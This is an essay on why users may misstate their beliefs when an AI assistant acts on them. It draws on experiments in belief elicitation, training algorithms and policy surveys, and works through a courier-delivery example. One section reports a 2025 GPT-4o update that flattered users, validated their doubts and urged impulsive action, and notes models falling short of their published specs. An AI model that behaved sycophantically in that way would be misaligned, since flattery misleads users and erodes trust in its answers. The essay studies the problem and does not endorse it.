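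Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and P. J. Healy showed in 2018 that when one task is chosen at random for payment, a person should treat each task as if it were the only one. This holds if her preferences satisfy statewise dominance, the assumption behind honest answers on the price list. They also showed that without stronger assumptions about preferences, paying for one task at random is essentially the only scheme that works.

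A few people in Copenhagen hedged deliberately. Four of those paid for one random task, and six more in other versions of the game, made sure they would be right in exactly one task, which gave them a known 50% chance of being paid. Someone who thought the other player had a 0.6 chance of choosing X could have raised that chance to 60% by choosing Y and guessing X. Blanco and colleagues suspect that these people disliked relying on odds they didn't know.

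Researchers have also tried paying little for the belief question compared with the game. This gives players less reason to change how they play, but it can make their stated beliefs less accurate. In the worked case, cutting the full quadratic payment from $10 to $1 would lower the player's best report from 0.50 to about 0.31, because that small payment is all she earns if her partner defects.

Another approach is to ask the player about a stranger's move instead of her partner's. This weakens the link between the two payments but doesn't remove it if she thinks people in general are either cooperative or not. The same would be true if the assistant asked the courier user about a stranger's parcel from her own post office, because a strike would delay both parcels.

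### Identifying a belief despite the stake

Some theorists have tried to get around the impossibility result by adding assumptions or asking different questions. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) offers two procedures. One assumes that money can bring only so much satisfaction, and presumably requires very large payments. The other first infers the person's outside stakes from her choices. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) proposes an experimental design for people who value money differently in different outcomes.

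In Tsakas's more recent proxy method, the proxy for the courier user could be whether her parcel passes through a northern sorting center, as half the parcels from her office do. If she gives a 0.6 chance that a late parcel went north and a 0.35 chance that an on-time parcel did, her probability of lateness must be 0.6 for the overall chance to be one half. Each bet on the sorting center applies only if the parcel is late or only if it is on time, so she can't use it to move money between those outcomes. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that once the method has identified a belief, ordinary choices are enough to identify the person's values too. The assistant could then calculate how bad a late parcel would be for her.

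The method is untested on this kind of problem and sensitive to mistakes. If she said 0.4 instead of 0.35, the assistant would infer a belief of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Tsakas lists other practical problems, including errors in how people update their beliefs, the need to reason about outcomes that haven't happened, and the difficulty of explaining the incentives.

### Hedging and influence in the courier example

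People hedge when they use an answer to insure against an event, and they exert influence when they use it to change what the listener does. The two motives can push the same person's answer in opposite directions. Suppose the courier user would lose $80 if her parcel were late, and the assistant will send it by post whatever she says. She has $100 left for the month and the same square-root satisfaction as before. Under the $10 quadratic rule, she should report about 0.74 instead of her true belief of 0.6, so that she earns more if the parcel is late. If her answer decides the delivery method, she is tempted to say 0.12 to keep the courier.

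Hedging also depends on how much money she has. If she had $10,000 and took all of it into account, her best hedged report would be 0.601. People in experiments often seem to consider only the money at stake in the experiment, so real users might hedge more. But this kind of hedging requires a payment for accuracy, which assistants don't normally offer. She would still have a reason to influence the delivery even if she were rich, risk neutral and unpaid.

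Paying for one task at random doesn't remove that reason. It works in the laboratory because a subject's stated belief has no effect on the game. But suppose the assistant flips a coin to decide whether to act on the user's answer or pay her the quadratic score for it. Her answer then affects what she gets whichever way the coin lands. If she falsely reports 0.12, she has a 50% chance of getting a courier worth $18 to her and a 50% chance of losing $2.30 in score. The full payment would have to exceed about $78 to deter her, the same as without the coin.

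With a $10 payment, the lie stops being worthwhile only if the assistant acts on her answer less than about 11% of the time. For a user who believes the probability is 0.2 and would lose $200, the limit is about 0.6%. The rest of the time, the assistant would have to choose a delivery method without using the answer. By the assistant's estimate, always using the post would leave a user who would lose $300 worse off by $6 on average, while always booking the courier would waste an average of $20.40 for a user who would lose $80. The London researchers could leave the game unpaid without such a loss because they doubled the rate for whichever task they paid.

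The assistant can't remove the user's stake in when the parcel arrives either. Whenever it paid for her answer, it would also have to compensate her for the $80 she would lose if the parcel were late, and it doesn't know the amount.

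## Experiments where people knew they were steering an algorithm

In the tests of payment rules and hedging, people could gain money by misreporting a belief, but nobody made decisions for them based on what they said. In the experiments closest to the courier user's position, researchers told people that an algorithm would learn from their behavior and then act on what it learned. Nearly all of these experiments recorded actions, such as turning down money or skipping a song, so they are better evidence on whether people steer algorithms than on whether people misstate probabilities to do so.

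### Teaching an AI to make fair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a way to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30%. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people reject more of these low offers when they think an AI is learning from their answers.

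In their first experiment, 213 online participants each accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. A label said whether each offer came from an AI or another person, which made no reliable difference. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the offers of $1 to $3 (p = 0.01) but no more of the higher ones. Judging by the published test statistics, the gap was about 0.36 standard deviations, which is modest compared with how much people differed from one another.

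These participants had a selfish reason to be strict. Their bonus would rise from 5% of what they earned in one randomly drawn round to 15% in the follow-up, so they might earn more by teaching the AI to make higher offers. A second experiment therefore added 107 people who knew that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to meet it themselves (p = 0.69). Both groups rejected unfair offers more often than the 101 people who heard nothing about training, by roughly 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations. Both groups also accepted fewer fair offers, probably because they rejected more $4 offers, which hadn't happened in the first experiment.

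Participants gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers, though. Turning down $3 cost a participant 15 cents if the computer drew that round and nothing otherwise, or about 0.6 cents on average. If all six amounts came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average. By contrast, keeping the courier is worth $18 to a user who would lose $80 from a late parcel. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so with more money at stake they might also stop paying to improve an AI.

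The researchers also didn't tell people how the AI would learn. People might have assumed it was learning to make fair offers, or to keep as much money as it could, and their assumption presumably determined what they tried to teach it.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). People again rejected more unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. In one version the researchers removed the webcam icon, in case it made people feel watched, and the effect remained. According to the university's release, fairness cost participants "a few bucks", but if these experiments kept the earlier bonus rates,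 it cost them a few cents.

The researchers then invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. People who had trained the AI the first time kept up their stricter behavior. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the first session lasted about five minutes and the second took place two or three days later.

Such a habit could mislead an assistant. Suppose the courier user gets used to saying 0.1 because that answer keeps the courier. If the assistant later promises not to act on her answer and asks again, she may still say 0.1, and the assistant would mistake this for her real belief.

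It isn't clear why people behaved this way, and the researchers didn't ask them. Kool suggested in the Washington University in St. Louis release that training may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. An AI learning from these choices would overestimate how much money people ordinarily give up for fairness. In a similar example from Treiman, people training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully, and the car would then behave oddly in a city where everyone else runs yellow lights.

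### When the profitable lesson is an unfair one

In the earlier experiments, a selfish person who expected to meet the AI and a fair-minded one could both have had reasons to reject low offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) separated these motives in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having the AI instead learn to respond to proposals, which either the participants or other people would make in a later session. A participant who wanted as much money as possible should therefore have accepted low offers, because doing so earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later.

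In three experiments, people rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberately calculating their own gain. But someone can think carefully and still reject an unfair offer on principle, so the result is stronger evidence that people weren't calculating their own gain than that they weren't deliberating at all.

If people do follow intuition, the courier user might exaggerate the risk, because people usually get more protection by sounding more worried. But the lie that would help her is to understate it. By exaggerating, she would mislead the assistant and still lose the courier.

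### Who the algorithm's decision affects

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used larger sums and an algorithm that actually learned from people's choices. They put students in Frankfurt into pairs and made one member of each pair the "dictator", who made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with their partner. One option, which the researchers call selfish, always gave the dictator at least as much as the other option did. A standard prediction algorithm then used those choices to predict a 31st. Each pair received the payments from the predicted choice and from one of the 30 actual choices, drawn at random. Participants earned about €13 on average.

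All the dictators knew they were training an algorithm. The groups differed in whom the algorithm's decision affected and, in a companion paper, in how much of its training data came from each dictator. That paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), reports the last three groups in the table. Each group had between 29 and 34 dictators. The right-hand column covers only games in which the selfish option gave the dictator more and the partner less.

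| What the dictator's choices helped the algorithm decide | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for their own pair | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Also payments for a later pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| The same, and the first pair earns extra money from the later pair's results | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but the first pair may have to swap the extra money | 58.7% | 48.4% |
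| Payments for their own pair, which the two may have to swap | 63.9% | 58.2% |
| Payments for their own pair and another, with half the training data | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| Payments for their own pair, with 1% of the training data | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| Payments for another pair only | 70.9% | 68.5% |

Telling dictators that their choices would also affect a later pair changed almost nothing. This seems to conflict with the ultimatum-game experiments, where people gave up money to improve an AI that only strangers would meet. But those experiments compared people training an AI with people who weren't, whereas all of the Frankfurt dictators were training one. Being generous also cost more in Frankfurt. And judging by the published standard errors, the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a drop of about seven percentage points in selfish choices.

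Dictators made fewer selfish choices when what they taught the algorithm could hurt them. In the fourth group, they had a 50% chance of getting the partner's share of the extra money instead of their own, and selfish choices fell from 73.0% to 58.7% (p < 0.001). They also took about 41% longer over each choice. Some of the drop in selfish choices is self-interest, since a dictator who may receive the partner's share has a reason to care how big it is. But Klockmann and colleagues calculate that a dictator who cared only about money would still have made the selfish choice in 80% of games.

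In the companion paper, dictators with less influence over the algorithm chose more selfishly. The increase in selfishness was significant both for those who supplied half the training data (p = 0.045) and for those who supplied 1% (p = 0.025). Having less to gain from training the algorithm doesn't seem to explain this, because dictators who trained it only for strangers had nothing to gain from its decision, yet they behaved like the group with the most influence. Klockmann and colleagues think people felt less responsible when others were also training the algorithm.

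In theory, a user's temptation to lie shrinks in proportion to her share of the training data. In the Frankfurt experiment, most of the change in behavior had occurred by the time the dictator's share fell to half, although the groups are too small to distinguish 77.3% from 79.2%. Klockmann and colleagues worry that algorithms trained on pooled data will learn to be selfish. But if the sole trainers were generous partly to set the algorithm a good example, the pooled data may be closer to how people ordinarily behave. The experiment can't show whether this is so, because every group's choices trained an algorithm.

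In the companion paper, dictators in the last three groups also predicted, after making their own choices, what an algorithm trained by other dictators would choose. They earned €1 for each correct prediction. Average predictions did not differ significantly between the groups, but the algorithm never used the predictions, so nobody could steer it by lying about their beliefs. For each additional selfish choice (out of three) that dictators predicted, their own share of selfish choices was about nine percentage points higher. They may have been excusing their own behavior or assuming that other people were like them.

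### Listeners who change what they click

A music app learns what to recommend from what its users play, skip and like, and its designers often assume that these actions show only what people think of the songs. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each item in the way that suits her best at that moment. A strategic user also considers what the algorithm will recommend next, so she might skip a cat video she would enjoy to avoid being shown only cat videos afterwards. A naive user's behavior shouldn't depend on how she thinks the algorithm works or on whether she expects more recommendations. The researchers could therefore test for strategic behavior by changing these beliefs and checking whether people acted differently.

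In one experiment, 657 online participants used a custom-built music player for two five-minute sessions. About half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest thought the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest learned nothing new. The player chose songs at random throughout, so the differences in behavior between groups could not have come from the algorithm playing each group different music.

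People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among people who thought listening time did. Expecting personal recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, make 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song.

Telling people that an algorithm pays attention to likes comes close to asking for likes, so some participants may just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, yet people who read them rated 3.0 fewer songs than people given no information. Participants who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, although no instructions mentioned these controls.

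One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people wanted better recommendations, the information about likes should have mattered most to those who were going to receive them, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. People may steer algorithms partly out of habit, as Cen and colleagues suggest about the group that expected no recommendations. But expecting recommendations led frequent users of music apps to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for other participants (p = 0.03), presumably because frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations.

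A listener who rates more songs isn't lying, and may be giving the algorithm better information. But nearly half of the participants said afterwards that they steer the algorithms they use in daily life, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid getting too many of them. The survey question gave examples of such tactics, which may have encouraged people to say yes. Someone who won't press "like" on a favorite song because the app would then play too many similar ones is like the courier user who would lose $300 from a late parcel, since both are compensating for a fault in how the system interprets them.

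### Employers with a reason to be honest

The wish to influence an algorithm can also make people more honest. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) relied on this in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, an experiment on what employers look for in graduates. Researchers who study hiring often send out fake applications and count the replies, which deceives employers and wastes their time. Kessler and colleagues instead asked employers to rate resumes that the employers knew were invented. In return, an algorithm used each employer's ratings to find real students who would suit them.

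Suppose an employer cares about work experience and not about grades. If their ratings show this, the algorithm finds them experienced candidates, but if they pretend to care about grades, it finds them people they don't want to hire. A misleading rating hurts only the employer who gives it, because the algorithm is meant to match each employer's own preferences. Similarly, Boutilier's expert has no reason to lie when the decision maker would always take the action the expert wants.

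Changes to this arrangement could make the ratings less honest or less careful. If employers were competing for the same few students, they might overstate their interest in the best ones. An employer who thought the university would read the ratings might hide a prejudice. An employer who didn't expect to hire anyone through the scheme would have little reason to rate carefully.

The change most relevant to an assistant would be to have the algorithm correct employers' beliefs. Suppose an employer gives high ratings to students with good grades because they believe such students stay in a job longer, but the algorithm has records showing that they don't. If the algorithm asked about this belief and then gave less weight to the employer's preference for good grades, an employer who still wanted those students would have a reason to deny the belief and claim to like good grades for their own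 sake. This would put them in the same position as the courier user.

Kessler and colleagues also separated preferences from beliefs. An employer's reply to a fake application depends both on how much they want the applicant and on how likely they think the applicant is to accept a job, much as a courier purchase depends on both a loss and a probability. The researchers therefore asked employers to rate each resume twice, once for their interest in hiring the candidate (a preference) and once for how likely the candidate would be to accept an offer (a belief). Because employers stated their interest directly, they couldn't seem more interested in a candidate by distorting the second rating.

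### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have asked users to state a belief that an AI then used to infer what they value. The experiments on steering used bargaining games, a music player and resumes, not a chat assistant or a system that remembers its users. Dandekar and colleagues' self-driving experiment measured preferences, and participants in every group knew their answers were for training.

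Researchers could run the missing experiment with a small version of the courier example. They could state the probability on the screen, as Danz and colleagues did with their urns, so that they would know what each participant believes and could recognize a misreport. Suppose a participant reads that her local office delivers 60% of parcels late. A late parcel would cost her $8 of her earnings, and a courier costs $3. Most participants should buy the courier, because it would save them an average of $1.80 after its cost.

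The assistant knows only that 12% of parcels across the city are late, not the participant's loss or her office's record. It asks her how likely she thought a late delivery was, infers her loss from her answer and her purchase, and then chooses how to send her next parcel. The researchers would randomly give each participant one of four descriptions of what happens to her answer.

| What she learns | Answers that earn her the most |
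|---|---|
| The assistant will ignore her answer | All the same |
| The assistant will use it to choose her next delivery, with no details | Depends on how she thinks the assistant works |
| The assistant will use it, and will keep the courier only if she says 12% or less | 12% or less |
| The assistant will use it, and will rely on her probability instead of its own | All the same, because she always keeps the courier |

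Comparing the first and last groups would show whether people change their answers just because an assistant will use them. People in the third group also have a clear reward for lying. If people in the second group follow their intuition, many might say more than 60%, and the assistant would take away the courier they were trying to keep.

In the Pittsburgh urn experiment, about 20% of reports were wrong when people saw no details of the payment and the stated chance wasn't 0.5. If a reason to lie raised that to 35%, the researchers would need about 140 people per group, each giving one answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

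They could also test whether paying for accuracy helps. In the third group, a participant who cares only about her average earnings should still lie if the full quadratic payment is $4, because saying 12% would reduce her accuracy payment by only 92 cents on average. If the full payment is $16, she should be honest, because the lie would cost her $3.69. The computer could decide whether the post would have been late even when the parcel went by courier, so it could score every answer.

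This design makes the lie unusually easy to justify, because the participant knows that the assistant has the wrong figure for her office. A second experiment could ask people about their own post offices, where they might really disagree with the records. The researchers could assign participants at random to three groups, telling one that their answers would affect only the next delivery, another that the assistant would store them, and the third that a developer would train a future model on them. They couldn't tell whether any one person was honest, but a difference between the groups' average answers that was too large to be chance would have to come from what people knew about how their answers would be used. The researchers could also ask everyone again a few days later, after promising that the assistant would ignore the new answers, to see whether the shading had become a habit.

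## Evidence from systems in use

Outside laboratories, people often answer questions that decide what they get, such as when they apply for a benefit or an insurance policy. These questions are mostly about facts or preferences rather than probabilities, so they are an imperfect guide to the courier user. But the stakes are real, and in Colombia researchers can compare answers from before and after the government gave out its scoring formula.

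### A poverty score with a cutoff

In the 1990s, Colombian towns began sending interviewers door to door in poorer neighborhoods for a "Census of the Poor". The interviewers asked about housing, utilities, schooling, income and family members, and a formula turned roughly two dozen answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that scores suddenly began to bunch just under the cutoff when local officials received the formula.

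An earlier version of the paper, Camacho and Conover (2010), reports that the national planning agency explained the formula to officials in a presentation and a pamphlet sometime after July 1997. From 1998, far more people had scores just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. Camacho and Conover also calculated scores from household surveys taken in 1993, 1997 and 2003 that had no effect on anyone's benefits. Those scores showed no jump at the cutoff of 47. The 1993 survey had served as a pilot for the census and used almost the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain the bunching.

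They estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. The cost was roughly 7% of the health and social security budget.

There is very strong evidence that answers were changed, but much of it suggests that officials changed them, not the families they interviewed. One town recorded interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people who lived in different neighborhoods but all had a score of 31 and identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them fell below the cutoff. Scores also clustered below the cutoff more where elections for mayor were closer, which suggests that politicians were lowering scores to win votes.

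Some families probably lied too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their belongings or borrowing children for the interview. They also cite work by Martha Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals in the second census, which began in 2003. For that census, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder to aim for an exact score, but anyone can guess that looking poorer helps. The courier user would find it harder to guess which way to lie. But if someone posted the rule online, thousands of users could copy the same winning answer, much as the officials did.

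The interviewers in Colombia could at least see the house and ask for identity cards and birth certificates, but an assistant has nothing comparable to check a stated belief against.

### Surveys that may set policy

Governments also survey people about how much they would pay for public projects such as cleaner rivers. Economists have long worried that people overstate these amounts because they don't have to pay them. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) tested whether people answer differently when they think their answers could affect the decision.

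In 2009, 220 people in Quebec City voted yes or no on 12 proposals to plant trees on farmland, each priced between C$10 and C$75. In three of the four groups, a vote could lead to a real planting that everyone in the session had to help pay for. In the group with the clearest rule, a die roll picked one proposal, and its chance of going ahead equaled its share of yes votes. The fourth group paid nothing and was told only that a government agency would receive the results, which the other groups were also told.

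Under the clearest rule, a vote can only raise or lower the chance that a single project goes ahead. If the project is worth C$45 to someone and would cost her C$50, voting yes makes it more likely that she will lose C$5. She therefore does best by voting honestly, whatever the others do. Vossler and colleagues show that honest voting is not always best if one vote might affect several policies. For example, someone may vote yes on an expensive project she doesn't want if she expects the government to use the votes to design a cheaper one later.

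The estimated average value of three rows of trees along 600 meters of road was C$45.05 in the group with the clearest rule and C$59.63 in the survey group, 32% higher (p = 0.01). Afterwards, participants rated how much they thought the authorities would consider their choices. When Vossler and colleagues included only the survey participants who thought they had more than a weak influence, the difference from the paying groups was no longer statistically significant.

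That left only 30 of the 55 people in the survey group, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Stronger evidence comes from within the survey group, where people who thought the authorities would pay more attention placed less value on each extra meter of trees (p < 0.01). But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who trust the government to listen may differ in other ways from people who don't.

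If the result holds, people can answer more honestly when their answers have consequences. But in Quebec, as with the employers who rated invented resumes, honest answers led to the results people wanted. The courier user has the opposite incentive, so telling her that her answer matters may make her think harder about both the post and what to say.

One group in Quebec had to pay but didn't know how the votes would decide which project went ahead. A quarter of its members said they had considered how others might vote, compared with about an eighth in each of the other paying groups. Even so, the group's valuations were not significantly different on average. Vossler and colleagues speculate that people who can't see how a false answer would help them mostly give honest ones. They warn that this may not hold on a hotly debated topic, where people have more reason to look for an advantage.

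### Assistants that agree with their users

A user's stated belief can also change what a chat assistant tells them. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that what users disclose about themselves can change a model's answers even to factual questions whose correct answer is the same for everyone.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

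OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since promised to add such tests and to hold back models whose behavior raises concerns.

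A user who presses thumbs-up may think the answer is correct, or she may just enjoy hearing that she is right. Because a rating can reflect either or both, a system that learns from many such ratings can learn to agree with people even if every rating is sincere.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The episode is therefore better evidence of how this tendency arises than of how strong it is in current models.

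### Hiding a belief to get a frank answer

Suppose the courier user wants to know whether she is worrying too much about the post. She tells an agreeable assistant that she thinks the chance of a late delivery is 0.6. The assistant's own estimate is 0.12, but it moves a quarter of the way toward hers and says 0.24. If lateness would cost her $200, the courier seems worth $48 when it is really worth $24. She pays $30 for it because the assistant mixed her own belief into its answer.

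If she suspects this, she has a reason to keep her belief to herself. She could ask how often parcels from her office arrive late without giving her own view, or she could say that a colleague puts it at 0.6. She could also ask in two separate conversations, claiming to believe 0.6 in one and 0.2 in the other. The assistant would answer 0.24 and 0.14, from which she could work out that its own estimate is 0.12.

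Here she misreports her belief to stop it from influencing the assistant, whereas the courier user in the original example misreports a belief to influence the assistant. Either kind of misreport can mislead the assistant about what the user wants. Suppose lateness would cost her only $50. If the assistant stores the false 0.2, it will infer from her courier purchase that lateness would cost her at least $150. If it stores 0.6 as a colleague's opinion and assumes that she agrees with the delivery records, it will infer at least $250.

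It is unknown how many users present their own opinions as someone else's to keep a model from simply agreeing with them. The number is hard to estimate from conversation records, because a user who asks about a colleague's opinion may really have a colleague who holds it. OpenAI's Joanne Jang has said that the company doesn't want users to feel they must word their questions carefully to avoid this kind of agreement, so the company at least recognizes the incentive to do so.

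It is also hard to tell whether an assistant is simply agreeing with a user or learning from her. If the user mentions that her local office lost two parcels last month, the assistant has good reason to raise its estimate. A fair test would give the assistant the same evidence each time and change only the opinion the user expresses.

An assistant that moved only partway toward the user's reported probability would still not send her parcel by courier if she answered honestly. When she reports 0.6, the assistant infers a loss of $50, multiplies it by its adjusted probability of 0.24, and values the courier at $12. However far the assistant moves toward her number, short of adopting it completely, she keeps the courier only by reporting 0.12 or less.

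### What developers' rules say about a user's views

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025), which describes how the company's assistants should behave, ranks instructions by authority. The company's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, instructions from businesses that build products on its models, users' requests, and finally "guidelines". An assistant may set aside a guideline without a direct request if the context or the user's history suggests that the user would want this. In OpenAI's example, a user's request to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

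This ranking helps an assistant decide whose instructions to follow, but not whether a statement is true. "I think the post will be late" isn't an instruction, but it may count as context, and an assistant that remembers it might handle the user's later parcels differently without being asked.

The rule against sycophancy is firmer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists it as a default at the level of users' requests as of February 2025. The October version of the Spec lets users and businesses override defaults at that level only explicitly. If the rule is still at that level, the assistant shouldn't agree with an opinion just because a user states it, though a user could still ask for encouragement instead of criticism.

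OpenAI has since addressed mistaken beliefs more directly. Its October 2025 revision added examples for users who express delusions, in which the assistant acknowledges their feelings without reinforcing the false idea. According to its release notes, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". These changes apply more to what an assistant says about a belief than to what it later does because of that belief.

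Under a rule from September 2025 that is closer to the courier case, an assistant that takes actions should stay within a scope the user has agreed to, openly or by implication. If the courier user thought she was just answering a question about the post, she hadn't obviously agreed to let the assistant cancel her courier. But the Spec recommends clarifying questions when the right action depends on assumptions about what a user wants, which gives the assistant a reason to ask her something.

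Anthropic relies more on judgment than on ranked rules. In a post introducing a new constitution for its model Claude, the company says it uses the document in training. It prefers to explain its reasons because specific rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. It wants Claude to speak frankly and to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. By that standard, Claude should tell the courier user that only 12% of parcels arrive late, then let her buy the courier anyway if she wants. Quietly using her answer to switch her to the post would be neither frank nor respectful of her right to decide.

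OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that AI systems need a clear public framework. A framework of general principles gives users no threshold to aim for, so publishing one is much less risky than publishing a formula with a cutoff, as Colombia's planning agency did. But general principles don't tell the courier user what will happen to her parcel if she says 0.6. She may reasonably assume that a helpful assistant will take her worry seriously and give her the courier, in which case she will answer honestly and not get it.

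Published rules don't give an assistant a way to check what people tell it. OpenAI's Model Spec acknowledges that in other companies' products, an assistant can't know whether there is a separate user. Some people make false claims about themselves to get help that an assistant's safeguards would otherwise block.

A model's behavior can differ from its developer's published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against these rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It cites GPT-4o, which was overly agreeable even though OpenAI's Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Those models are now old, but Anthropic also warns readers of its constitution that Claude may not always live up to it.

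### What assistants remember

Some assistants use memories of earlier conversations to personalize their answers. OpenAI mentioned this as a feature of its o3-pro model in its June 2025 release notes. A month earlier, in its account of the GPT-4o update, the company said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory did so in general. If an assistant remembers a user's opinions and tends to agree with them, a user who wants a frank answer may have to keep her view out of all her earlier conversations as well as the current one.

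Users also may not know which of their statements the model can still see. According to the *Model Spec*, this can happen in very long conversations because ChatGPT drops parts of them, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant parts. Suppose the courier user says 0.1 to keep the courier and later admits in the same conversation that she really believes 0.6. If only one of these statements remains, the assistant's understanding of what she believes depends on which one it is.

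Showing her what the assistant has stored would only partly help. She might see "thinks the post is late 10% of the time" and recognize her false answer. But she can't correct the loss the assistant inferred from that answer unless the assistant shows her the loss too.

### Why bunched answers don't reveal beliefs

A developer could look for the same pattern that Camacho and Conover found. Suppose 1,000 courier users state their beliefs about the post, and 200 of them report 0.12 or less. Then someone publishes the assistant's rule, and 500 of the next 1,000 answers are 0.12 or less. If the two groups of users are otherwise alike, about 300 of the later answers dropped to 0.12 or less because the rule was published.

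The developer still wouldn't know which 300 users had changed their answers. If nobody's real belief has changed, a user who reports 0.1 has only a 40% chance of being one of the 200 who would have reported it before. The developer also wouldn't know whether any one of the 300 really believes 0.2 or 0.9. In Colombia, the surveys that weren't used to make decisions gave a rough idea of where the missing scores had come from, but only for the population as a whole.

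Unlike a family's schooling or television, people's beliefs can also change when they hear the rule. Publishing the courier cutoff tells users what the delivery records show, so some who believed the chance of lateness was 0.6 may accept 0.12 and report it honestly. Others may still believe 0.6 but report 0.12 to keep the courier. If lateness would cost each user $100, those who changed their minds would no longer think the courier was worth $30, while the others would still want it. The assistant would infer from their answers that lateness would cost each of them at least $250, and it would keep booking the courier for all of them.

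## Ways an assistant could ask, and what each would need

The courier user has a reason to misreport because the assistant takes her answer, replaces her probability with its own, and decides for her. The assistant could ask in ways that weaken or remove that reason. Researchers have tested some of these ways in surveys and laboratories, but nobody seems to have tested them on users of an AI assistant, so what follows about the courier is inferred from theory and arithmetic. Unless another figure is given, suppose that a late parcel would cost her $80.

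### Stating the disagreement

The simplest change is to let her decide. The assistant asks how likely she thinks a late delivery is, tells her that 12% of such parcels arrive late, and then sends the parcel whichever way she chooses. A false answer gains her nothing, because she can keep the courier by asking for it.

If she accepts the 12% figure, the courier is worth $9.60 to her, so she switches to the post and saves $20.40 on average. Moving halfway from 60% to 12% would also be enough to make her switch, because she wants the courier only while her belief is at least 37.5%. If lateness would cost her $300, she keeps the courier whichever figure she believes.

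Her reaction also helps the assistant estimate her loss. She paid for the courier when she put the probability of lateness at 0.6, so lateness must cost her at least $50. If she accepts the 12% and cancels the courier, it must cost her less than $250. If she keeps the courier, either she would lose at least $250 or she doesn't trust the records, and the assistant can ask her which. It should ask for her own probability before giving its figure, because otherwise she may politely repeat the 12%.

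The main weakness is that she may be wrong and stay wrong. If she dismisses the records and they are accurate, she wastes an average of $20.40 on every parcel. The assistant also can't leave decisions to her if they put other people at risk, such as whether to send a lithium battery by air, or if they spend an employer's money. An assistant that books dozens of things a week can't stop to discuss each one. She also has to trust the assistant's figure, and she would have good reason not to if the assistant's owner earned more from ordinary post than from couriers.

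### Promising not to use the answer against her

An assistant that books things without checking first could promise never to use her answer to override her requests. If she asks for the courier and says 0.6, she gets the courier, and the assistant notes that lateness would cost her at least $50. It may use that to suggest a cheaper service, but not to cancel the courier.

The promise has to cover later decisions too. If the assistant has stored a loss of $50, it won't buy the $25 upgrade against delay, which it would have bought if the user had falsely answered 0.1. A user who expects such decisions, and who thinks delays are more common than the assistant does, has a reason to say 0.1 today even if today's courier is safe.

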